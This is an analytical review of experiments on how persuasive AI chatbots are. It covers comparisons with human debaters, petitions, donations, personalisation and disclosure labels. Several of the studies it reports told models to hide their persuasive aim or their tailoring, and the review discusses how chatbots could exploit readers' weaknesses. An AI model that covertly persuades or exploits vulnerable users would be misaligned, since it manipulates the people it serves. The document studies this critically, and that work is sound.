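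The format did not favour the humans, since debaters train to speak to judges and canvassers presumably talk more than they type. To keep out AI-written text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. A real campaign would let its staff paste in prepared answers. The results therefore compare persuasion in typed conversations composed on the spot, which is a narrower skill than persuasion in general.

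### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

Forty-three of the debaters came back for the second experiment. They first spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its prompt, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point.

The debaters did change how they argued. Their messages grew by 19%, and they made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, a rise of 54%. Their effect on opinion rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. Measured against the AI in the same experiment, their deficit shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The table's 4.6 for the uncoached debaters uses the AI's average over three experiments.)

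Making the AI's replies slower and shorter removed the debaters' deficit. In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once. The researchers then added a version of the AI that wrote about 51 words and waited about 92 seconds. Because the models did not reliably keep to a word limit, the researchers adjusted the limit each day to bring the running average back to the debaters' level. This version tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI beat the slowed one by 4.2 points.

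Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's lead comes from the amount of information it gives. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. Participants who talked to the slowed AI also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. These two ratings fell more than their ratings of enjoyment or of feeling understood.

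The tie between the debaters and the slowed AI fits that explanation poorly, though. If 1.6 extra claims were a 54% increase, the coached debaters made only about five claims per conversation, yet they had the same effect as an AI that made 12. Either their claims were better chosen or something else in their messages persuaded people, and the number of claims is probably partly a proxy for the length of the text. The experiment also changed length and delay together, so it can't show which mattered.

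The researchers used an automated system to fact-check the claims of every persuader, human and AI. Some models were more accurate on average than the human groups, and others were far less accurate. An operator could therefore have chosen a model that was both more persuasive and more truthful than a champion debater, but could not have identified that model from the persuasion results alone.

### Differences between frontier models

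Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared AI with video advertising, which campaigns already buy. They ran two experiments with 19,145 participants on two American policies, a $15 minimum wage and lower in-state college fees for illegal immigrants. They report the change in the share of people who took the persuader's side, rather than an average shift on a 100-point scale.

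In the first experiment, in August 2025, four leading models raised that share by an average of 20.3 percentage points on immigration, while a real advocate's video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the models raised it by 13.6 points. A technical fault had replaced the minimum wage video with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues took their advertising figure, 5.9 points, from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the samples. Both comparisons set a video of 30 to 60 seconds against a conversation in which the chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words. They fairly compare two things a campaign might pay for, but they don't show that the chatbot argued better.

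The second experiment, in November 2025, used newer models and always assigned a chatbot that disagreed with the participant. Half of the chatbots got a plain instruction to persuade, and the other half got the information prompt.

| Model | Overall effect (percentage points) | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
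| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Chen and colleagues rank Claude first and Grok last, with the same order on both issues. With the plain prompt, however, GPT-5 ranked above Claude. The margins of error on these pooled figures are wide, so I would not read much into a gap of two or three points. There is stronger evidence that GPT does worse with the information prompt, because the older GPT-4.1 also did 4.4 points worse with it in the first experiment.

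 The result also suggests that the expert study, which gave every model the information prompt, may have understated what some of them could do.

Chen and colleagues then had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on ten strategies. Citing sources and numbers had no clear association with how much people's views shifted. Suggesting an action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest association, but a chatbot may do this mostly with people who are already persuaded. Admitting uncertainty or trade-offs was associated with smaller shifts. If that link is causal, an operator who rewards persuasion will get a chatbot that admits uncertainty and trade-offs less often.

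### Petitions and donations

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots can also persuade people to act, which takes more commitment than marking an opinion on a scale. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, models tried to persuade people to sign one of several real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear war, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs. The researchers instructed the models not to reveal this aim. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate page, entered a name and email address and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

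The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral chat. In the first experiment, people also gave the organisation about 8p more from a bonus worth between 50p and £4.

The second experiment compared eight strategies. The information prompt had the smallest effect, 16.2 points, even though it was among the best at changing opinions. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments added 20.6. A prompt that let the model mix all the strategies had the largest effect, 23.7 points.

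Across strategies, effects on opinions and on signing the petition were not clearly correlated, but with only eight strategies, the true correlation could be anywhere from fairly strongly negative to strongly positive. A further analysis found that opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already had. The chatbots seem to have won over some people and got others to act on views they already held.

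The expert study ended with a similar test, on donations. Its 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and they asked for donations to the same charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude Opus 4.6, told to explain concretely what a donation achieves, raised about 17p more per person, and the canvassers raised about 6p more. With AI, the share of participants who donated was 6.0 percentage points higher, and those who donated also gave more.

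Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers. The gap of 10.8p is well established (95% confidence interval 6.4p to 15.1p), but the ratio is less certain because the canvassers' own effect could be anywhere from nothing to 12.8p. The stakes were also tiny, and an extra 6p per conversation would not justify a charity paying someone £140 an hour.

Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, including emotional appeal, and found it more empathetic. The researchers did not test a slowed-down AI in this experiment, so nobody knows whether speed and length also explain the donations.

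### Paid attention, typed text and fading effects

All these participants were paid to take part, which gave them a reason to sit through a 14-minute argument about pensions. Few residents would spend that long with the council's chatbot. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that the results carry over to ordinary use.

Nearly all the conversations were typed. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) included a spoken version, in which GPT-5 persuaded people more than a control conversation did. However, that version had only 24 participants, who could read a transcript as they talked, and no human persuader for comparison. A canvasser at the door or a trusted neighbour might be much more persuasive than a stranger typing.

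Most of the headline figures come from questions asked straight after the conversation. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants in the expert study, typically 10 months after the first two experiments and about five months after the others. The effects of both AI and human persuaders on opinion had shrunk substantially. Participants in the donation experiment got a new £1 to share, and the earlier conversation no longer detectably affected how much they gave.

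### Whether anyone can weigh 37 claims

Suppose the council chatbot that discloses whose side it is on makes 37 true claims in 14 minutes, about the same pace as in the most persuasive of the earlier British conversations. If it sends a resident six replies of about 300 words each, she has to read about 1,800 words and write her own answers in that time.

This is arguably still ordinary rational persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them, and a long list of true facts is not deceptive. Lin and colleagues found that their models relied on relevant facts and evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, finds this kind of result reassuring. The resident can also reread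 a typed message, ask about it or leave. We don't usually accuse a lawyer of manipulation for knowing the case too well, and a resident who hears 37 true things about the charge may end up better informed than one who sees a poster.

Being able to reject a reason in principle does a person little good if the next one arrives before she has thought about it. Hölbling and colleagues describe a standard theory in psychology that people weigh arguments carefully only when they have both the motivation and the ability, and otherwise rely on cues such as how credible the speaker seems. A large number of facts could work as such a cue. The resident would then be persuaded by the impression that the council has a strong case, without having assessed it.

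Some evidence suggests that listeners don't check the claims they hear. In the earlier British experiments, false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. In the expert study, AI's lead over humans was larger among people who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4 for the better informed. But that result fits both views, because people who know little have the most to learn from a list of facts and are also the least able to spot errors in it.

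The philosophical accounts also disagree here. Susser and colleagues could not easily call the volume hidden, since the resident can see how long the messages are, although she may not realise that their length is influencing her. The council fares worse under Klenk's account. If the chatbot writes 300 words because long replies win more support, its method is not explained by an aim to reveal reasons, even if everything it says is true. Someone who wanted the resident to understand the charge would probably give her five good reasons and wait.

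A rival chatbot arguing against the charge might not help. Argyle (2025), in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, points out that the ideal of the better argument winning works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. A second chatbot would add another position, but also another 37 claims to check. Stafford also describes a pessimistic view in which each side races to find facts that support its cause and makes them up when it runs out.

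The defence that these systems persuade by giving reasons is weakest for petitions and donations. Information was the least effective strategy for getting signatures. More effective strategies included asking for a series of small, escalating commitments, which works by making refusal feel inconsistent. A person who already supports the cause may welcome this pressure, but it doesn't give them a reason to sign.

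None of these experiments directly tested whether participants were weighing what they read. Researchers could test this by giving people the same number of claims but varying the quality of the arguments. If twenty weak arguments persuaded people as much as twenty strong ones, that would seriously weaken the rational defence. Researchers could also let some participants take a day to look things up before giving their final opinion.

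The council could cap its chatbot at a debater's speed and length without waiting for that result. The cap would reduce the chatbot's persuasive effect by about 4 points, based on the expert study's figures, and residents would have about 12 claims to think about instead of 37.

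## Experiments on adapting the message to the reader

A chatbot that can make only 12 claims instead of 37 has to leave out most of its case, and it could choose different claims for different residents. A shopkeeper might read about trade and a parent about asthma. Adapting a message to data or guesses about the reader is called personalisation. Political campaigners often call it microtargeting.

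### From a guess about the reader to a finished argument

An adaptive system first needs information about the reader, which it can get from a form, as the stop-smoking system STOP did, from notes on earlier conversations, or by inference. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) lists data from which algorithms can estimate personality, including Facebook likes, the wording of posts, card spending and smartphone sensor readings. The system then chooses its arguments and tone, and in a conversation it revises both as the reader replies.

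*ARGUS* (Hu, 2026) describes a system that uses an LLM for most of these steps and records the result of each one. The user supplies a claim and the side to argue.

1. The first module looks up background on the web if it needs any, and picks out the claim's assumptions and gaps.
2. The second describes the likely audience. It lists their positions, the belief or motive behind each one, the emotional themes that affect them, and their values. Hu calls this module a "theory-of-mind reasoner", after the psychologists' term for working out what other people think.
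3. The third divides the article into subtopics. It gives each one a main type of appeal (logic, emotion, credibility or evidence), searches for evidence where needed, and notes the objection that the reader will probably raise. An audience that seems resistant gets more emotion and credibility, and an analytical one gets more logic and evidence.
4. The fourth writes the article.
5. The fifth scores the draft, rewrites its weakest parts and keeps the best version.

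In one example, the system had to argue that autonomous cars have safety algorithms. The second module predicted that sceptics would dismiss "safety algorithm" as a marketing phrase. The plan therefore started with a definition of the term, followed by features such as automatic emergency braking.

ARGUS writes for an imaginary reader, since it is given no data about a real person. Most of the tests also used LLMs as judges. An LLM playing a sceptic rated ARGUS's arguments 7.75 out of 10 on average for how far they changed its mind, compared with 7.35 for arguments that the same model wrote from a single prompt. Three people who ranked arguments on 30 topics also preferred ARGUS, but Hu did not measure whether anyone's views changed. Removing the description of the audience weakened the arguments less than removing the plan, so much of the benefit may come from planning that would help with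 any reader.

Unlike ARGUS, which produces a finished article, a chatbot can revise its guess about the reader. It might mention discounts to a resident who calls the congestion charge unfair, guessing that she is short of money, then switch to exemptions when she says she is worried about her mother's carer. Noels and colleagues mention a donation chatbot with a separate mechanism that switches between logical and emotional appeals according to the mood of the other person's messages. An ordinary LLM can adapt without such a mechanism because it receives the whole conversation each time it writes a reply.

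### Letters to 2,553 smokers

*Cost effectiveness of computer tailored and non-tailored smoking cessation letters* (Lennox, Osman and colleagues, 2001) reports a randomised trial of STOP with 2,553 smokers from six general practices in Aberdeen. Everyone filled in the questionnaire, and the researchers then sent each smoker a tailored letter, a standard letter or just a note of thanks. They made the standard letter by running STOP on a blank questionnaire and tidying up the result, so both letters came from the same stock of text.

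Six months later, 154 people said they had stopped smoking. The researchers asked them for saliva samples, and laboratory tests confirmed 89 of the claims. The researchers counted everyone else as still smoking.

| What the smoker received | Confirmed quitters, all smokers | Confirmed quitters, under 20 cigarettes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored letter | 3.5% (30 of 857) | 4.3% (25 of 563) |
| Standard letter | 4.4% (37 of 846) | 4.9% (31 of 597) |
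| Thank-you note only | 2.6% (22 of 850) | 2.7% (16 of 582) |

The standard letter did best, although its lead over the tailored letter could easily be chance. The results are consistent with the tailored letter doing anywhere from 2.7 percentage points worse to 1.0 point better. A one-point benefit would matter, because the standard letter beat the thank-you note by only 1.8 points, so the trial doesn't prove that tailoring is useless.

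Reiter, Robertson and colleagues, in *Using a Randomised Controlled Clinical Trial to Evaluate an NLG System*, offer four possible explanations and say they don't know which is right. First, getting any letter from one's doctor may matter much more than its content. Second, tailoring may need far more knowledge than a multiple-choice form can supply. A single mother in a pilot study, for example, said that an earlier attempt to quit had failed because of the stress of a child's tantrum. Third, the team may have tailored the letters badly. Fourth, the letters may have helped some groups, such as heavy smokers, in numbers too small for the trial to detect.

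There is fairly specific evidence that STOP tailored its letters badly. Its rules followed a theory that people who aren't ready to quit need motivation more than instructions, so only about a third of the tailored letters gave practical advice on how to stop. Every standard letter included this advice, and the most common complaint about the content of the tailored letters was that there was too little of it. Tailoring the letters to individual smokers may have removed the advice they most needed.

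Lennox and colleagues report that 64% of smokers who got a tailored letter remembered it, compared with 46% for the standard letter, and 29% had kept it, compared with 19%. One smoker carried the tailored letter around to help resist the urge to smoke, while another found it patronising. Recipients did not rate it as clearly more useful or relevant than the standard letter. Recall was also an unreliable measure, because a fifth of the people who got only a thank-you note reported remembering a letter about quitting.

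A later British trial had a better result. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Smokers sent personalised letters are more likely to take up cessation services* reports that smokers who received a letter about their own health risks were twice as likely to attend a stop-smoking course as those who received a standard advertisement for it. But the personal letter also included an invitation to a taster session, so either the tailoring or the invitation could explain the difference.

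### Why studies of language models disagree

Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3 very short prompts, such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". In their first experiment, participants compared this ad with one for reserved people and marked which they found more effective. The more extraverted they were, the more they favoured the ad for extraverts. Across seven experiments on products, exercise and climate policy, with 1,788 people in total, messages that matched the reader's personality, politics or moral outlook had a clear advantage in 20 of 33 tests.

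Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found a similar result for political ads in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*. They used a language model to score how much each of ten real Facebook ads would appeal to people high in openness, a trait that covers curiosity and interest in new experiences. They then calculated the distance between each ad's score and each participant's own openness. In two experiments, with 440 and 804 people, participants tended to find an ad more persuasive when this distance was smaller.

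In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found no such advantage. They had 8,587 Americans report ten facts about themselves, such as age, religion, occupation and party. Most then read a 200-word message that GPT-4 had just written for them using between one and nine of these facts. Others read a message written without any personal data, or one tailored to false data about them. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved support for a policy position, compared with no message.

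| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to false data | Untailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

On average, tailored messages were no more persuasive than untailored ones, and on China and NATO they were clearly less persuasive. Using more facts about the reader didn't help either. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments for a policy may be much the same for everyone, that GPT-4 may misjudge what particular groups believe, or that it may reduce a varied group to a stereotype and alienate its members.

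The NATO row shows how studies can conflict because they make different comparisons. A researcher who compared only the first two columns would conclude that personalisation added 4.6 points. The third column shows that it lowered the figure by 2.8 points, and it looked helpful in the first comparison only because tailoring to the wrong person did more harm. Most of the experiments by Matz and colleagues, and the two with Facebook ads, compared good matches with poor ones. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison can't show whether matching helps or mismatching hurts.

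Their last experiment did include generic ads, which makes it the most useful of the seven. ChatGPT wrote ads for 297 people whose personalities the researchers had measured months earlier. People who first saw a personalised ad for a weekend in Rome were willing to pay $117 more than those who first saw a generic one. For Nike trainers, personalisation made no clear difference. An ad for a weekend away can offer museums to some people and nightclubs to others, which is harder to do with a shoe. It may be harder still with a policy, which is the same for everyone.

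The studies also measured different outcomes. Hackenburg and Margetts measured support for a policy, while the other two teams relied largely on people's ratings of how persuasive an ad was. When Matz and colleagues showed each person only one ad per topic, people rated ads matched to them higher, but their willingness to pay or donate did not clearly increase.

The two camps have argued mainly about the data used to tailor messages. *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) answers a letter from two of the researchers on the ChatGPT experiments, who had objected that simple demographic facts reveal much less than psychological traits. Hackenburg and Margetts respond that age, race and party strongly shape political views, and that real campaigns hold this kind of data, not personality scores. Both sides accept that GPT-4 may have tailored its messages too weakly. Readers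 of the tailored messages were only about 4 percentage points more likely than readers of untailored ones to think the text would suit someone somewhat like them.

Conversation could make personal data more useful, since a chatbot can see how someone responds to its guess about what will persuade them. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had people debate GPT-4 or another person. According to Noels and colleagues, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human opponent, and significantly more persuasive than one when it had a little personal information about the person it was debating. This suggests that the information helped, but directly comparing GPT-4 with and without it would give stronger evidence than comparing each version with humans.

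Other conversation experiments give less reason to think that personalisation makes messages more persuasive. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the large British experiments, personalisation added less than half a point. One likely reason is that even an "unpersonalised" chatbot adapts to what the person says. Once someone has explained their problem, knowing their age and party may add little.

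The most relevant results for deciding whether to personalise a message compare personalised messages with a good untailored one. In politics, these results range from a very small gain to a loss. The case for personalising is better for products about which tastes differ, but the evidence comes from a single weekend in Rome. Hackenburg and Margetts used a 2023 model and expect their result to be a lower bound on what later models can do.

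### Five days with a chatbot that remembers

These experiments all measured the effect of a single message or conversation, but many people now talk to the same assistant daily, and some assistants keep notes on them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The model was meant to give advice and was not instructed to change anyone's opinions.

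The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions. The memory version received a summary of the person's earlier conversations. The survey version received a description based on a long questionnaire about their personality, hobbies and life events. The third version received no information from outside the day's conversation.

Most of the changes over the five days occurred in all three groups. People felt closer to the chatbot, found it more competent, and became more accepting of sharing intimate information with an AI. The researchers attribute these changes to repeated exposure, which is plausible, but the study had no comparison group that didn't talk to a chatbot.

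Whether memory appeared to increase disclosure depended on how the researchers measured it. Participants in all groups rated their conversations as similarly intimate. The researchers also used software to count pieces of personal information in the messages. The count rose by about 0.16 per day with the version that had no information about the user and by about 0.25 with the memory version. The average over the five days was 3.3 with memory and 3.0 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. This analysis was exploratory and needs to be repeated. If the result is confirmed, people reveal more to a chatbot with memory without noticing, and a persuader could use that information in the next conversation.

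Other differences between the groups were small or hard to interpret. On the first day, people were less inclined to follow advice from either personalised version. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may put people off, but the memory version had no memories on the first day. The instructions to personalise, which both versions shared, are a better explanation. Personalisation did not clearly affect how creepy people found the chatbot or how much they regretted sharing information, so users could not rely on discomfort as a sign that they were revealing more.

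### What the reader doesn't know and nobody else can see

People often give information for one purpose that a persuader could use for another. A resident who mentions her mother's carer to ask about exemptions has not agreed to let the council use her family to persuade her, or store the detail for its next campaign. Using inferred traits is worse, because she can't withhold what a system has worked out from her spending.

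The tailoring itself may also be secret. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 not to make it obvious that it was tailoring the message, partly because voters disapprove of the practice and partly because real campaigns often hide it. They explained the study to participants afterwards, but a campaign that gave the same instruction would not tell its readers about the tailoring. If the campaign also exploited a reader's weakness, it would meet all of Susser and colleagues' conditions for manipulation.

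The Rome ads show how easily a system can start to play on a weakness. ChatGPT's ad for people low in conscientiousness, who tend to be disorganised and impulsive, asked "who cares about schedules and plans?" and suggested "some retail therapy". Such people might want a weekend like that, but the ad also encourages them to spend when they may already find it hard to control their spending. An ad that offered them free cancellation would have used the same trait to give them a good reason to book. Hu acknowledges a similar danger in ARGUS, which plans its arguments around the audience's "emotional triggers".

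Personalised messages are also hard to answer. The council's opponents can read a poster and reply to it. But its chatbot could tell drivers that the money will repair roads and cyclists that it will pay for cycle lanes, and nobody would see both promises. All chatbot conversations are private, but a journalist who tries an untailored chatbot learns roughly what other people read, while a tailored one shows her the version for journalists. Matz and colleagues think it will be nearly impossible to reconstruct what each person saw. They suggest holding the advertiser or platform to a standard of accuracy across all its messages. This would catch a high rate of false claims but not the council's two promises, since each might be true of part of the money. The council could address that by publishing which arguments its chatbot may use with which kinds of resident.

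The main argument for adapting a message is that it makes the text relevant and clear to the reader. A carer needs to know about the exemption for carers, which a standard leaflet might not mention until page four. Someone who reads with difficulty needs short sentences, and someone new to the country may need another language. These benefits help to explain why El-Sayed and colleagues gave personalisation a low risk ranking.

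This defence works well for facts about a reader's situation, because they affect which reasons apply to her, but less well for personality. Being anxious or extraverted may affect whether a resident would enjoy a lively weekend in Rome, but it has almost no bearing on whether a congestion charge is a good idea. A system that uses those traits to argue for the charge is selecting arguments by whether they will persuade her. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* describes the usual explanation for matching effects, which is that a matched message *feels* more relevant. The carer's exemption really is more relevant to her, but training based only on persuasive success does not reward a system for distinguishing real relevance from the feeling of it.

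### Small averages and vulnerable readers

Small average effects are a good reason to doubt that personalised messages alone will swing an election, but personalisation could still harm some people. An average gain of 0.4 points could come from 2% of people moving by 20 points and the rest not moving at all.

The existing experiments would probably miss such a group. Suppose that 5% of the people in the study by Hackenburg and Margetts were unusually vulnerable. About 275 of them would have read a correctly tailored message and about 69 an untailored one. If their answers had a standard deviation of 30 points, as in the invented trial of the council's chatbot, the margin of error on the difference between the two sets of readers would be about 8 points either way. Hackenburg and Margetts did find that tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 and over significantly more than younger people.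 This was one of several subgroup comparisons, so the difference may be due to chance, but the average across all ages does not show it.

Vulnerability is also often temporary, as with grief, debt or the first week after quitting smoking. Age, party affiliation and extraversion are poor predictors of it, and a system that follows someone's conversations from day to day could detect it much better than a questionnaire. Researchers can't ethically test how well a model exploits recently bereaved people, so direct evidence about those most at risk will probably remain scarce.

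An operator doesn't need that evidence to decide how to treat them. If manipulation is wrong even when it fails, as El-Sayed and colleagues' idea of process harm suggests, then playing on someone's grief is wrong whether it shifts their view by 20 points or not at all. But a ban on using any sensitive information would go too far, because a stop-smoking chatbot that knows a user is prone to panic can leave out frightening statistics and suggest talking to a doctor. Operators could reasonably let a system use signs of distress to reduce the pressure on someone, but never to increase it.

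## Experiments on telling readers about the AI and its purpose

A resident would probably read the council's arguments differently if she knew the chatbot was meant to persuade her. From an identity disclosure, she learns only that she is dealing with an AI, while from an intent disclosure she learns what the operator has instructed the AI to persuade her of, and how. "You are chatting with an AI assistant" is an identity disclosure, and it would be true of both the slanted chatbot and the open one.

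The main theory about why this matters is the Persuasion Knowledge Model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. According to the summary in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), people reinterpret a message once they recognise the tactic behind it, and a warning beforehand can make them argue back. For example, a resident may accept "traffic fell by 15%" if she takes it as information from a help service, but wonder which figures the council left out if she recognises that this one was chosen to win her over. On this theory, a notice should change people's responses only if it reveals a purpose they hadn't already noticed.

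### Labels that say the writer is an AI

In an early test, reported in *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (2020), Shi, Zhang and colleagues had 790 online workers talk with a chatbot that asked them to donate part of their $2 payment to Save the Children. About half saw the name "Jessie" beside every message, and the rest saw "Jessie (bot)". The label had almost no effect on whether people thought the chatbot was human. Among those who saw "(bot)", 36% believed their partner was human, compared with 34% of those who didn't.

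People who thought Jessie was human were more likely to donate. This doesn't show that believing the "(bot)" label reduces donations, because someone who enjoys a conversation may both give more and conclude that a person wrote it. Shi and colleagues also compared only the participants who believed the identity shown on the screen. Among them, those who saw "(bot)" made fewer donations, but this comparison has the same weakness.

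Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, used labels that participants believed. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told participants that an "expert AI model" or a human "policy expert" had written it, or told them nothing about the author. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this effect by 0.1 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), and there was no clear difference between the AI and human labels. However, calling the model an expert may have offset some distrust, and the researchers deliberately chose policies on which few people have firm views.

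Noels and colleagues describe two earlier studies that found labels matter. In one, people disliked vaccine messages labelled as AI-written. In the other, they rated an AI adviser as less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. Labels seem to change people's opinion of the source more easily than how they act on its message.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject. They told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was an "expert". Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and the other beliefs by about 5, with no clear difference between the two groups. In the "expert" group, 45% later wrote about their partner as if it were human, and 21% suspected an AI. If people are persuaded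 mostly by facts, as *Just the Facts* suggests, it makes sense that the label mattered little.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for COVID-19 conspiracy theories. The 554 British and American participants had negative attitudes to the vaccine. Their belief fell by 7 points when they knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 when they thought their partner was a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. They also saw the supposed human as more neutral. Ballot and colleagues suggest that the result differed because health is a more personal subject and people have become warier of AI since the earlier experiment.

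Part of the gap may come from removing 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which left about 180 in that group. If those 87 had moved by 7 points, like the people who knew they were talking to an AI, the full group's average would have been about 11 points instead of 13. If they had not moved at all, it would have been about 9. An honest AI label therefore probably weakened the debunking, but perhaps by less than the reported gap.

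### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared identity disclosure and intent disclosure in the same experiment. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra. The chatbot used the information prompt from the earlier British experiments, including the instruction not to reveal its goal. The researchers presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

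The experiment randomly assigned participants to three groups. The control group saw a plain chat window. The identity group first saw a card, for at least ten seconds, with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a statement that their partner was a chatbot, not a person. A banner repeated this throughout the chat. The intent group saw the same card with a warning that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion". The card also stated the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted the start of its prompt, and disclosed that the chatbot had been told to hide its aim.

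| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy (points) | Participants who openly disagreed in the chat |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 | 7.1% |
| AI label | 13.1 | 7.5% |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 | 15.5% |

An ordinary significance test can't establish that the AI label made no difference, because a small study can miss even a large effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test. They decided in advance that a difference of less than 3.7 points either way would be too small to matter, then checked whether the data ruled out anything larger. After adjusting for people's starting opinions, the difference between the label and no label was 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −2.0 to 2.1. The whole interval lies between −3.7 and 3.7, so any effect of the label was small. (The test uses a 90% interval because it combines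 two one-sided tests, each with a 5% risk of error.)

The most likely explanation is that people already knew they were talking to an AI without the label. In the control group, 98% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing an AI label. People in the identity group had not overlooked the label, since 97.8% of them remembered it.

Labels may have more effect where people can't tell that an AI was involved, or where its involvement bears on whether a claim is true. A generated photograph of a flood is no evidence that the flood happened, but the quality of an argument for a congestion charge doesn't depend on who wrote it. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which warning labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations.

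The intent disclosure cut the shift in opinion roughly in half. People in that group reported arguing against the chatbot more in their heads, found the conversation more manipulative and felt colder towards the chatbot, though they were not clearly angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than the control group, so they did not simply leave early.

They also judged the campaign more harshly than the identity group did, rating its methods less acceptable and supporting stronger penalties against it, each by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. The AI label alone did not have these effects. A campaign that cares only about winning support therefore has good reason to display the label and disclose nothing more, which is all that Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires of an ordinary chatbot's provider.

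Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that they tested the disclosure as a package, so they can't tell whether people reacted to the purpose, the method or the instruction to hide the aim. The council's chatbot would not hide its aim, so it might lose less support by disclosing its purpose. The researchers also used a single model and prompt, chose policies on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, and recruited only in the UK. People might get used to such notices over time. Participants had to chat for at least two rounds, so the experiment couldn't measure how many people would refuse to talk at all.

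The experiment had no control group that chatted about a neutral topic, so all three figures are changes in opinion from before the chat to after it. If opinions would have risen by 2 points anyway, the disclosure cut the persuasive effect from 10.6 to 4.3 points, a reduction of about 60%. The comparison between the groups is valid whether or not opinions would have risen anyway.

### Warnings that don't come from the operator

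A school or a public broadcaster could warn people about AI persuasion without knowing what a particular chatbot has been instructed to do. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning of about 50 words in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning was that LLMs can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Participants then talked with a model that argued about housing policy or another political topic. The warning reduced the change in their views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), with no clear loss of trust in generative AI.

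That percentage may make the effect look more certain than it is. The warnings reduced the shift by 2.1 points, and the average shift without a warning was 8.4 points, which suggests a reduction of about a quarter. The two calculations weight the experiments differently, so neither fraction is exact, but both show a real benefit from a measure that takes very little effort.

In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the model would take. This reduced the shift by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning alone. The result could be consistent with the British one, where stating the purpose was decisive, because the British comparison was with a label that didn't mention persuasion, whereas the American general warning had already raised the possibility. The American estimates are also imprecise, so the experiment could have missed a moderate extra benefit.

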